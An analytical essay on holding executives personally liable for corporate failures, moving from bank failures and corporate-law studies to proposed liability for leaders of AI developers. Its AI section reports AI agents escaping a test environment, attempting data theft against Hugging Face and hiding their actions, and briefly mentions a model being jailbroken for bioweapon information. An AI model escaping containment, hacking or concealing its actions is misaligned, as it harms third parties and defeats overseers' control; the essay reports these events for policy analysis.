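After the 2008 crisis, the FDIC authorised suits against some 1,200 people over about 150 failed banks, but executives paid little themselves. The FDIC demanded $900 million from three former executives of Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, and settled in 2011 for about $64 million. Insurers paid most of this. The executives gave up some pay they were still owed and together paid little more than $400,000 in cash. Federal rules stop banks from insuring managers against penalties that a regulator imposes,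 but not against damages in a suit like this one.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. It had put customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were uninsured, so customers rushed to withdraw them. In January 2025 the FDIC sued former chief executive Gregory Becker, former chief financial officer Daniel Beck, and more than a dozen other officers and directors. The FDIC accused them of pursuing short-term profits and ignoring regulators' warnings (Nayak, 2025, *FDIC Sues Ex-SVB Executives for Billions Over Bank's Collapse*).

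In October 2025 a federal judge allowed the FDIC's suit against former Silicon Valley Bank executives over the bank's failure to go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure*, 2025). The suit was still under way in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*.

A related case gives some idea of its prospects. SVB's former parent company tried to recover about $1.7 billion from the FDIC, which replied that the parent had helped mismanage the bank. Officers and directors who worked for both companies had allegedly made the bank buy billions of dollars of low-interest bonds, sell the hedges that protected it against rising interest rates, and pay its parent a $294 million dividend.

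In February 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled that California law holds former Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) officers to an ordinary negligence standard, while the business judgment rule still protects directors (Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026)). After a three-week trial that ended in July, Freeman accepted evidence that mismanagement had cost the bank at least $4.52 billion on its securities, as Octus reported, and rejected the claim by SVB's parent company.

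This ruling did not decide whether the executives are liable, but it suggests that the officers in particular may have trouble defending themselves. It also shows that a court can examine a lawful business gamble when the standard is negligence. However, the defendants could not repay such a loss. Fifteen defendants with $10 million each could cover about 3 percent of it.

### Signing the accounts and returning pay

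After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every American public company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no important false statements, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over its disclosures. An officer who certifies a report they know to be false can face up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if they do so wilfully. Some AI bills would require similar certifications about safety.

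Signing a false certificate is a crime whether or not the company is solvent or anyone has lost money. The signature makes it harder for executives to say that the accounts were someone else's responsibility, but prosecutors still have to prove what the executives knew. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud.

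Sarbanes-Oxley lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) make a company's chief executive and chief financial officer repay a year's bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. The misconduct does not have to be their own. In 2011 the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

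An SEC rule adopted in 2022 requires a listed company that corrects its accounts to recover any bonus from the previous three years that its executives would not have received on the correct figures, even if the error was innocent. The company may not reimburse the executives or pay for insurance against the loss.

Neither kind of repayment would help much against a reckless but honest strategy. SVB disclosed the fall in the value of its bonds in its accounts, and it never corrected those accounts. But banks can write broader conditions into their pay contracts. Wells Fargo's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. That is far more than the directors of WorldCom or Enron paid, and the board could cancel the part Stumpf had not yet received without winning a lawsuit.

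British regulators require banks to hold back part of senior managers' bonuses for several years and to pay much of it in shares or similar instruments. In October 2025 they cut the longest waiting period from eight years to four. If the bank fails, the unpaid shares are worthless anyway, like the founder's shares in the earlier illustration, so the power to withhold them adds no deterrent. Cash that a manager has already received is a better target, but it has to be recovered from the manager.

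American law lets the FDIC recover two years' pay from the executives and directors substantially responsible for a financial company's failure, but only if the government closes the company under a special procedure. That procedure is for companies whose collapse would threaten the whole financial system, and it has not yet been used. It did not apply to SVB, which the FDIC took over under the ordinary rules for failed banks after a state regulator closed it. A Senate committee approved a bill in 2023 to extend pay recovery to executives of failed banks, but that Congress ended without passing it.

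| Measure | What triggers it | Does it depend on the company's solvency? |
|---|---|---|
| British fine or ban | Failure to take reasonable steps, or another breach of conduct rules | No |
| Section 36 offence | A reckless decision that causes the bank to fail | The bank must have failed |
| FDIC suit for damages | Gross negligence, or ordinary negligence in some states | The bank must have failed |
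| Prosecution for false certification | Certifying a report known to be false | No |
| Repayment of bonuses under SEC rules | A correction of the company's accounts | Not formally, but a failed company may never correct them |
| Bonus withheld or reclaimed by the bank | Whatever the pay contract specifies, such as misconduct | Unpaid shares are worthless after a failure |
| Pay recovered by the FDIC under the special procedure | Substantial responsibility for the company's failure | The company must have failed or be close to failing |

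### What bankers report about the British regime

British regulators and banks have surveyed people subject to the senior managers regime to try to find out whether it works. For its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), the PRA sent a survey to 140 firms, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94 percent said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83 percent saw an improvement in their own working practices or those of close colleagues.

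Other surveys gave similar results. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* relied on interviews with 45 people at 15 banking firms and on conversations with trade and regulatory bodies. The FCA did not check what people said against the firms' documents. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and concluded that banks had become more cautious, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*.

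This is weak evidence that behaviour changed. The PRA urged caution because firms were answering questions from their own regulator. They had little reason to tell it that its rules had achieved nothing. The managers who answered for each firm were also in charge of implementing the regime there, so they were partly judging their own work. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10 percent of the roughly 1,500 firms that the PRA regulates.

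None of these surveys compared banks with similar firms outside the regime. Banks also faced new rules on capital and pay after the crisis, and those rules could have made managers more careful.

Employees' opinions of their leaders are slightly better evidence. In a Banking Standards Board survey, the share of staff who agreed that their leaders take responsibility when things go wrong rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. But the group surveyed changed over those years, and a leader can accept blame without running the bank more safely.

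Records of what firms did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, they reported nearly 400 incidents that led them to cut someone's bonus, but the PRA could not show that the regime had led to more or larger cuts. Firms must also tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In the first four and a half years, they reported only 16 cases involving senior managers, although there were about 7,850 senior management roles. Either senior managers rarely broke the rules, or firms seldom disciplined or reported those who did.

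Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the industry had become more averse to risk, and some partly blamed uncertainty about what managers were expected to document. The regime was meant to make bankers turn down loans that could endanger their bank, but critics of personal liability predict that bankers will also turn down sound loans because the paperwork is too risky for them personally. The PRA did not ask which risks bankers had stopped taking, so the survey does not show whether they were avoiding dangerous loans or sound ones.

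## Whether personal exposure changes behaviour

Surveys of British bankers could not show whether the senior managers regime made them more careful, because nobody compared them with similar bankers outside it. Several other studies compare people or companies that stood to lose more or less after a change in the law with similar ones that the change did not affect. None of these studies is about a catastrophe, and only some involve a real threat to a manager's own money.

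### Bankers who married before and after a reform

Under traditional common law, a wife's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. In the nineteenth century, American states passed laws that let a wife keep her property separate. Some of these laws protected only new marriages, so a banker who married after one took effect had less to lose than a colleague who had married before it.

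Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers had married before or after a reform that reduced their personal liability. Banks whose managers had married after the reform borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most.

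The study's main weakness is that bankers choose when and whom to marry. Those who married after a reform may have been younger or more ambitious than the rest. The last finding partly addresses this, because youth alone would not explain why the bankers with the most newly protected wealth took the greatest risks. However, bold bankers may have been more likely to marry rich women.

A banker who becomes less timid will make more sound loans, but has no reason to make more fraudulent ones or hide losses. So even if the older rules had made bankers too timid, as critics of personal liability could argue, the loss of that timidity would not explain fraudulent lending or hidden losses.

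This is the best available evidence that personal wealth matters, because the bankers could actually lose theirs. D&O insurance did not yet exist, so no insurer would pay their creditors for them. They also stood to lose property outside the bank, which kept its value when the bank failed, unlike the founder's shares in the earlier illustration.

### Nevada's protection for managers

In 2001 Nevada gave directors and officers much broader protection than Delaware's exculpation clause. By default, they no longer owe damages for breaching their duties, even the duty of loyalty, unless they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. The change applied to every Nevada company without a shareholder vote, according to *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021). It is useful to researchers because companies received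 the protection without having to seek it.

In *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, Donelson and Yust (2014) found that after the change, Nevada companies lost value, performed worse and had to correct more accounting errors. Their chief executives' pay also depended less on results. Value fell most at companies whose investors had the least protection against bad management.

Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disputes the fall in value. Donelson and Yust compared Nevada companies with others of similar market value in the same industries, but their final sample contained only 132 companies. Eldar repeated the comparison with 204, including some that had moved into or out of Nevada, and found only a trivial and statistically insignificant fall. The share prices of 106 Nevada companies also did not drop around the time the law passed.

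Eldar also notes that about two thirds of the Nevada companies in his sample had already exempted their managers through their charters, so the law changed little for those companies. If the law affected only the other third, an average fall of 2 percent across all the companies would mean a fall of 6 percent among those it affected, so the true effect may not be small. But chance can more easily produce such a result when a law affects fewer companies.

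Shareholder value is a poor measure of danger to outsiders. The $10 billion company in the earlier example gains $150 million on average by skipping the safety measure, so if weaker liability led its managers to skip it, the share price would rise along with the risk. The accounting errors are more relevant because they suggest carelessness, and Eldar's replication did not cover them. But the median Nevada company in Eldar's sample had assets of only $16.8 million, so few of these companies could have caused a catastrophe.

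A second Nevada law took effect in October 2017. It discouraged courts from following Delaware's decisions, made it harder to sue managers successfully, and confirmed that directors need not put shareholders first. *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) compared 151 companies incorporated in Nevada with 3,041 incorporated elsewhere, over the two years before 2017 and the two years after.

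Compared with the other companies, the Nevada companies' market value fell by 4.2 percent for a given amount of assets, and the interest margin on their loans rose by 6.4 percent. The loan result is informative about risk because lenders gain nothing if a gamble succeeds but lose money if it ruins the company. Directors also became less diligent. The share of companies with a director who missed more than a quarter of board meetings rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the average share was 4.1 percent.

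Bennett and colleagues also found that ratings of how companies treat outsiders fell. Environmental ratings dropped by about 6 percent, and social ratings, which cover employees, customers and communities, dropped by about 16 percent. The law had given directors more freedom to look after these groups, but directors seem to have treated them worse.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the law changed directors' duties as well as their liability, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Nevada managers had also had most of the protection from liability since 2001, and the new law largely removed doubts about it. Ratings measure a company's practices rather than its number of accidents.

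All 151 companies were incorporated in Nevada, so anything else that happened to Nevada companies in 2018 and 2019 could look like an effect of the law. The usual statistical tests also tend to overstate certainty when only one state changes its rules. However, the fall in value remained when Bennett and colleagues left out gambling companies, and when they left out companies with headquarters in their state of incorporation.

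### Companies that buy more insurance

If the threat of paying makes managers careful, then insurance should make them less careful. American research associates weaker managerial liability, including through D&O insurance, with lower company value, more accounting corrections and dearer loans, according to a review of the literature by Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*

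The studies of insurance are hard to interpret because riskier companies may buy more of it. Suppose half of all companies are risky, with a 10 percent chance of an accounting error each year, and half are safe, with a 2 percent chance. If 80 percent of the risky companies and 20 percent of the safe ones buy extra cover, errors will occur at 8.4 percent of the companies with extra cover and 3.6 percent of those without. Insurance would appear to more than double the error rate even though it had no effect.

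Researchers can allow for observable differences between companies, such as size and industry, but managers may buy insurance because they know about dangers that do not appear in any database. A law that forced some companies to change their insurance would provide a better test. Germany's compulsory deductible might have done so if most managers had not bought separate policies to pay it.

Insurance also makes the Nevada studies harder to interpret. Black and colleagues found that outside directors of American companies almost never pay damages themselves, so a law that shields them from damages removes very little financial risk, and any effect it has must come mostly from something else. *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) concludes that liability laws matter even though almost all directors have insurance, and suggests that directors want to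 avoid the time and expense of a lawsuit.

The American results are therefore weak evidence of how a manager would act if a disaster could really cost them $9 million. Such a threat might change behaviour much more than the ones researchers have studied, and it might also deter more people from taking the job.

### Directors who leave

India provides the best evidence on who leaves. Before 2014, Indian company law held managers personally liable but not independent directors, who take no part in running the company. The Companies Act of 2013 made independent directors liable for wrongdoing that they knew of and consented to, or that occurred because they had not acted diligently. They could face civil and criminal penalties, companies could not indemnify them for corporate wrongdoing, and few companies had D&O insurance.

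Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange between 2010 and 2016, using 27,775 yearly observations of independent directors. The share of independent directors leaving their boards rose from 10.2 percent in the year before the new liability to 13.9 percent in the year it began, then fell to 8.6 percent. The average board had 4.7 independent directors, so the initial rise was about one extra departure for every six boards.

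Departures of independent directors rose by 3.0 percentage points over the two years after the reform. Departures of inside directors, the comparison group, whose liability did not change, rose by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points.

Directors were especially likely to leave companies that had broken stock exchange rules or were in industries known for corruption. They also tended to leave companies that outsiders find hard to monitor, and those that paid them little. Many gave up all their independent directorships, and those who did became less likely to return to another board.

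Companies lost some valuable directors after India increased liability. Directors with training in accounting, finance or law had been less likely than others to leave before the reform but became more likely to leave after it. Investors' reactions to the replacements implied that companies were worth 1.16 percent less. But directors with poor attendance also left at a higher rate, and those who stayed attended more meetings. In Nevada, attendance worsened when the state reduced liability.

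The main weakness is that India changed other rules at about the same time. Most of the extra departures came between April and September 2014, just after the new liability began. But October 2014 was the deadline for new rules on the eligibility, pay and yearly review of independent directors, which could also have made them leave. A comparison with inside directors cannot rule this out, because some of those rules applied only to independent directors. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen had a law firm list the simultaneous reforms, tested them, and concluded that they did not explain the result.

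American evidence on how the risk of lawsuits affects the recruitment of directors is mixed. A 1999 court ruling made it harder to bring securities class actions in several western states. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* found that companies then recruited better independent directors, though only among some kinds of candidate. Delaware's Supreme Court later made it easier to challenge the pay that directors award themselves. Delaware companies then added better-qualified independent members to the committees that set pay, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019).

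One possible explanation is that qualified people accept liability for things they can control. A member of a pay committee can avoid trouble by setting reasonable pay. An independent director in India could be liable for misconduct elsewhere in the company, and directors of companies that are hard to monitor were the most likely to resign. If this is right, a penalty for failing to carry out a specific safety duty would drive away fewer qualified people than liability for whatever goes wrong.

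Executives may also be less likely to leave than outside directors, for whom a board seat is usually a part-time job. India's managers were already personally liable before the reform, yet only 7 to 10 percent of inside directors left each year. That rate does not show how many able people had refused such posts.

### Pollution by companies with protected parents

The best evidence about harm to outsiders concerns parent companies rather than managers. The Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* ruling narrowed parents' liability for their subsidiaries' pollution, but it changed the law only in some parts of the United States. Courts in those parts had held a parent liable for an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up if it controlled the subsidiary or could have. Courts elsewhere had already applied a similarly narrow rule.

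Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in one kind of area with plants in the other that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic pollution into the ground than the others.

Measures such as modifying equipment to reduce pollution became 15 to 17 percent less common at these plants, while cheaper measures such as better record-keeping did not change. The plants did not produce more or employ more people. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries in weak financial condition, where a parent was most likely to have had to pay. Shavell's theory of the judgment-proof company predicts this pattern.

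The share prices of the most exposed parent companies rose by about 1 percent around the time the Supreme Court heard the case. Shareholders therefore gained from a ruling that led to more pollution. This confirms that studying share prices alone can miss harm to outsiders.

The main weakness for this question is that no manager's personal liability changed. Individuals may respond differently, because a parent company can be liable for far more than any individual could pay and has lawyers who follow Supreme Court cases. However, the increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, which rewards them for taking risks. The company's liability therefore seems to have affected pollution partly through what executives personally stood to gain.

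### From ordinary losses to a rare catastrophe

The table shows how far each setting is from a manager who must decide whether to buy a $200 million safety measure.

| Setting | Whose liability changed | Threat to a manager's own money | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England, 1867–1880 | Bank managers | Real, with no insurance | Risky lending and losses in a depression |
| Nevada, 2001 and 2017 | Directors and officers | Usually small, because of insurance | Company value, accounting errors, loan costs, ratings |
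| India, 2014 | Independent directors | Real, with little insurance | Departures, attendance, company value |
| United States, 1998 | Parent companies | None directly | Pollution and efforts to reduce it |

The closest comparison is the New England bankers, who took more risk when they had less to lose. Much of the damage appeared only when a severe depression arrived. The *Bestfoods* study also offers some reassurance, because parent companies responded to costs they might face decades later, and only if a subsidiary could not pay.

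But bank failures and pollution claims were familiar events, so executives could work out their risk from what had happened to other companies. The government's list of toxic sites, for example, contains more than 1,300 facilities, and a clean-up costs $43 million on average. No head of an AI developer has yet paid for a catastrophe, so AI executives have no such experience to learn from.

People who have never seen a disaster may underestimate its likelihood, and someone who thinks a disaster is impossible will ignore a penalty of any size. In the earlier illustration, the safety measure cuts the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, and a salaried manager buys it if a disaster would certainly bring them a $3 million penalty. If the manager believes the reduction is only a tenth as large, the necessary penalty rises to $39 million. The increase is more than tenfold because the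 measure still costs the manager $20,000 but seems to save only $500 on their stake in the company, instead of $5,000.

Personal liability might even select for people who underestimate risk. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, and ten candidates for chief executive guess between 0.1 and 3 percent. The prospect of a heavy penalty will put off those with the highest guesses, so the job will tend to go to someone who underestimates the danger. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among the founders of AI companies, and believes that psychological biases are strongest for catastrophic risks. The Indian study shows that liability can change who serves as well as how they behave, though it did not measure how directors judged risk.

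Deterrence also depends on whether anyone will discover who was at fault. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales used internal documents to study the chemical company DuPont, whose pollution eventually cost it around $1 billion. They concluded that polluting was a rational choice for DuPont given the probability of detection, even if prevention would have cost less than the damage to people's health. Liability, regulation and concern for reputation all failed to stop the company, partly because it controlled the information about its pollution.

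DuPont still existed when its victims took it to court. A catastrophe, however, might leave nobody to impose a penalty, and studies of bankers and boards cannot show that managers would respond to the threat of one in that case.

The existing results carry over much better to penalties for a breach of duty before any harm occurs. Skipped tests and false reports, like the hidden losses in New England and the missed board meetings in Nevada and India, happen often enough for managers to see others punished. A manager who faces a real personal penalty for skipping required tests will probably skip fewer of them. This makes a catastrophe less likely only if the tests help prevent one, which is an engineering question beyond the scope of these studies.

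### A study that would settle more

Researchers cannot tell whether personal liability prevents catastrophes just by counting them, because catastrophes are too rare. If personal liability halved a company's chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, a study would need about 4,700 company-years of data with personal liability, and as many without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The 151 Nevada companies would take 31 years to provide the data for one of those two groups. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a study of them would take much longer, and it would mean waiting for disasters that everyone wants to prevent.

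A more practical study would take an industry with many similar sites, such as chemical plants or mines, and measure precautions that engineers know reduce accidents. Suppose 60 percent of plants normally complete urgent safety repairs on time and personal liability raises this to 70 percent. About 350 plants in each group would be enough to detect the change.

A regulator that introduces a new rule in stages can choose by lot which plants come first, though it would be unfair to choose by lot which managers to punish and which to excuse. One group of plants would start with a personal penalty for a named manager who neglects a repair, another would start with a larger fine on the company, and the rest would stay under the old rules until later. The comparison needs the company fine because the main alternative to personal liability is a heavier penalty on the company, rather than no penalty.

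The regulator would have to forbid companies and insurers to reimburse the managers, and check the managers' pay for hidden compensation. Otherwise a weak result might mean only that the managers never bore the penalty. Inspectors should visit without warning and without knowing which group a plant is in, because managers who fear liability may improve their records more than their equipment.

The study should include both rich companies and companies close to insolvency. If the theory is right, a larger company fine will work well at the rich companies and badly at those near insolvency, while the personal penalty will work at both. If the personal penalty adds nothing even at companies near insolvency, that would seriously weaken the case for it.

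Researchers should also record who resigns, who replaces them, and which projects the plants abandon. An independent panel could judge whether those projects were worth their risks. That would help separate useful caution from excessive caution.

New laws may provide further evidence, though it will probably be less useful. *Nevada v. Delaware* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that Delaware has recently narrowed its courts' scrutiny of self-dealing, Nevada has extended its protection to controlling shareholders, and Texas now lets companies opt in to similar limits on liability. The Nevada change could provide evidence about founders, who are often controlling shareholders. But companies in Texas choose whether to accept the protection, which creates the same problem as in studies of insurance. All these laws also concern duties to the company and its shareholders,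 so researchers would have to measure everyone else's safety separately.

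## Proposals aimed at the leaders of AI developers

In an October post, the US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called on prosecutors to charge AI chief executives "when their products break the law". He did so after several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers. In the best-known case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, tried to steal data and hid what they had done, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Their target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

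Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, so a prosecutor would struggle to name a person who had committed a crime. Several recent proposals would change that, though most are less clear about executives than their supporters suggest.

### Penalties for companies, promises from boards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act penalizes only companies. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can owe up to $1 million if, for example, it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York's law also penalizes developers, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

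*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to check them. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this approach because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". That is a good reason to keep detailed technical duties out of a statute, but a weaker reason to spare an executive who lies about test results, because whether a report is false doesn't depend on what the technology can do.

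The California law's rules on internal reporting could affect executives indirectly. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report dangers. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. A director who has received such a warning cannot easily claim ignorance later, which would matter in an oversight suit or under any new law that punishes leaders based on what they knew.

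California also stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Victims who sue an executive must still show that the executive took part in the wrongdoing. IAPP reports that two newer California laws cover audits and independent safety assessments. An outside auditor could discover a skipped test before anyone gets hurt.

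The leaders of several AI companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation.

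A voluntary promise gives nobody the power to fine a director who ignores it, but it could still have some legal effect. If a company tells the public that its board oversees safety when it doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as deceptive. Shareholders could also cite the promise as evidence that the directors knew safety was central to the business. But the FTC's case would normally be against the company, and the shareholders' claim would concern a duty the directors owe to the company.

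### Making an officer sign

An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was following the bill's safety rules. Perjury carries up to four years in prison in California.

Startup investors objected that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how other people would misuse their software. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Legislators removed the perjury clause anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The law California passed a year later does not require an officer's certificate.

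Wiener was right about perjury, but the certificate was broader than necessary. The safety rules depended on judgments about which risks and precautions were reasonable, so an honest officer could be unsure whether the company was complying. An officer can be much surer that staff ran a particular test and that the company published the real result. A certificate limited to such facts would resemble the one chief executives already sign for their companies' accounts.

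But such a certificate deters only dishonesty, because a chief executive who truthfully reports that a model failed a safety test can still release the model without having signed anything false.

Some federal bills would create duties, and Congress could require executives to certify in writing that their companies have met them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

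The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model. Developers could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that is 0.002 percent of its value. A personal penalty for an officer who knowingly disobeyed such an order might be a stronger deterrent. It would also be relatively easy to enforce, because an order to switch off a particular model leaves little doubt about what the officer had to do.

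### Twenty years for building superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of their bill, states that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" it. The ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that people could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

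A company that broke or tried to get around these rules would face the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as forced closure and dissolution. Persons could get up to 20 years in prison. Gizmodo takes this to apply to "the individuals in charge", but Sanders and Casar's summary refers only to "persons", which ordinarily covers an engineer who trains a banned system as well as a chief executive.

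A chief executive who knowingly ordered the work would be guilty as an accomplice under general criminal law. A chief executive who negligently failed to stop it might not be guilty unless the final text also covers responsible corporate officers, as the Clean Water Act does. Some employees of AI companies support the bill even though it could apply to them. They include a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

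A ban would outlaw a kind of gamble that company law now permits, so directors who knowingly approved a banned project would breach their duty of loyalty to the company.

The definition is the weak point, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a model that beats most people at mathematics and programming but fails at simpler work matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The new agency could reduce this problem by publishing specific tests or limits on computing power.

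Dissolving a company destroys its founders' shares while they are still valuable, so it threatens founders in a way that a fine after a disaster cannot. Suppose a risk-neutral founder's whole fortune is in the company, and a banned system would double the company's value. The founder would either double that fortune or, if caught, lose it all, so dissolution alone is a sufficient deterrent only if the authorities have at least a 50 percent chance of detecting the project. If the system would make the company ten times as valuable, the chance has to be at least 90 percent. Below those levels, deterrence also requires the threat of prison.

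Violations of limits on computing power may be easier to detect than most corporate crimes. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments could enforce such limits through the few companies that control the supply of specialised AI chips. A training run that needs an enormous data centre is also harder to hide than a skipped safety test. Detection would become harder if developers learned to build equally capable systems with much less computing power.

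According to Fortune, the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Mark Zuckerberg has proposed nearly the opposite policy. He wrote that the safest course with superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it", Gizmodo reports.

### Liability for what AI agents do

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which generally applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer system without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the existing law's use against AI companies, according to Roll Call.

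According to 葉, the bill would make people who operate an agent criminally and civilly liable if they knew that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute.

For developers, the bill therefore requires proof only of negligence. Prosecutors could usually show that a leading developer knew its agents could hack, because such companies test for that ability. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, the two sides would argue over whether the safeguards were reasonable.

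Courts would find it especially hard to decide whether safeguards were reasonable for open-weight models, because users can run these models on their own hardware and remove their safety limits. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. If courts decided that a removable safeguard was not reasonable, releasing a capable model openly could become a crime.

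Murphy has said that executives could go to prison under the bill, but its reported provisions cover "operators" and "developers" and do not single out executives. If "developer" means only the company, prosecutors would have to charge its executives as accomplices, which normally requires proof that they knew about the crime and meant to help. An executive who carelessly left out a safeguard could then go unpunished while the company was convicted. A definition that included responsible officers would close this gap.

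Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were wary of new rules. Senator Joni Ernst said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." American prosecutors would have little power over the leaders of a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI. A British security firm got Moonshot's Kimi K3 model to give dangerous information about biological weapons, according to 葉.

Each required safeguard takes time and money, so competition with China is a reason to choose them carefully. It has less to do with who should pay if a company leaves them out. Once legislators have decided that a safeguard is worth its cost, a personal penalty slows American companies further only if it makes executives more cautious than the rule requires. That could well happen if the rule demands "reasonable" safeguards and nobody knows what counts as reasonable.

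LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress let victims of AI cyberattacks sue developers, and make developers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths from such attacks. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. These changes would help victims of ordinary attacks, for which a large developer can pay, but they would not increase the most that the company can lose.

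Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products help people commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). Forkast describes a state proposal that would extend criminal liability to a system's owners, controllers and distributors, and to those who profit from its deployment. Courts could impose fines, order payments to victims, appoint a monitor and suspend the business. Taken literally, the proposal would cover investors with no say over safety, and punishing them would not make the system safer.

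### Leaders who knew the danger

Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, proposes penalties for leaders who underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, hide problems from regulators and the public, or release a system they know poses serious risks. The proposal leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, and earlier cofounded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He writes that personal responsibility at Nutrafol made him look for dangers not on any checklist and meant that bad news reached him early. This is one founder's recollection, and founders who felt no such pressure are unlikely to write about it.

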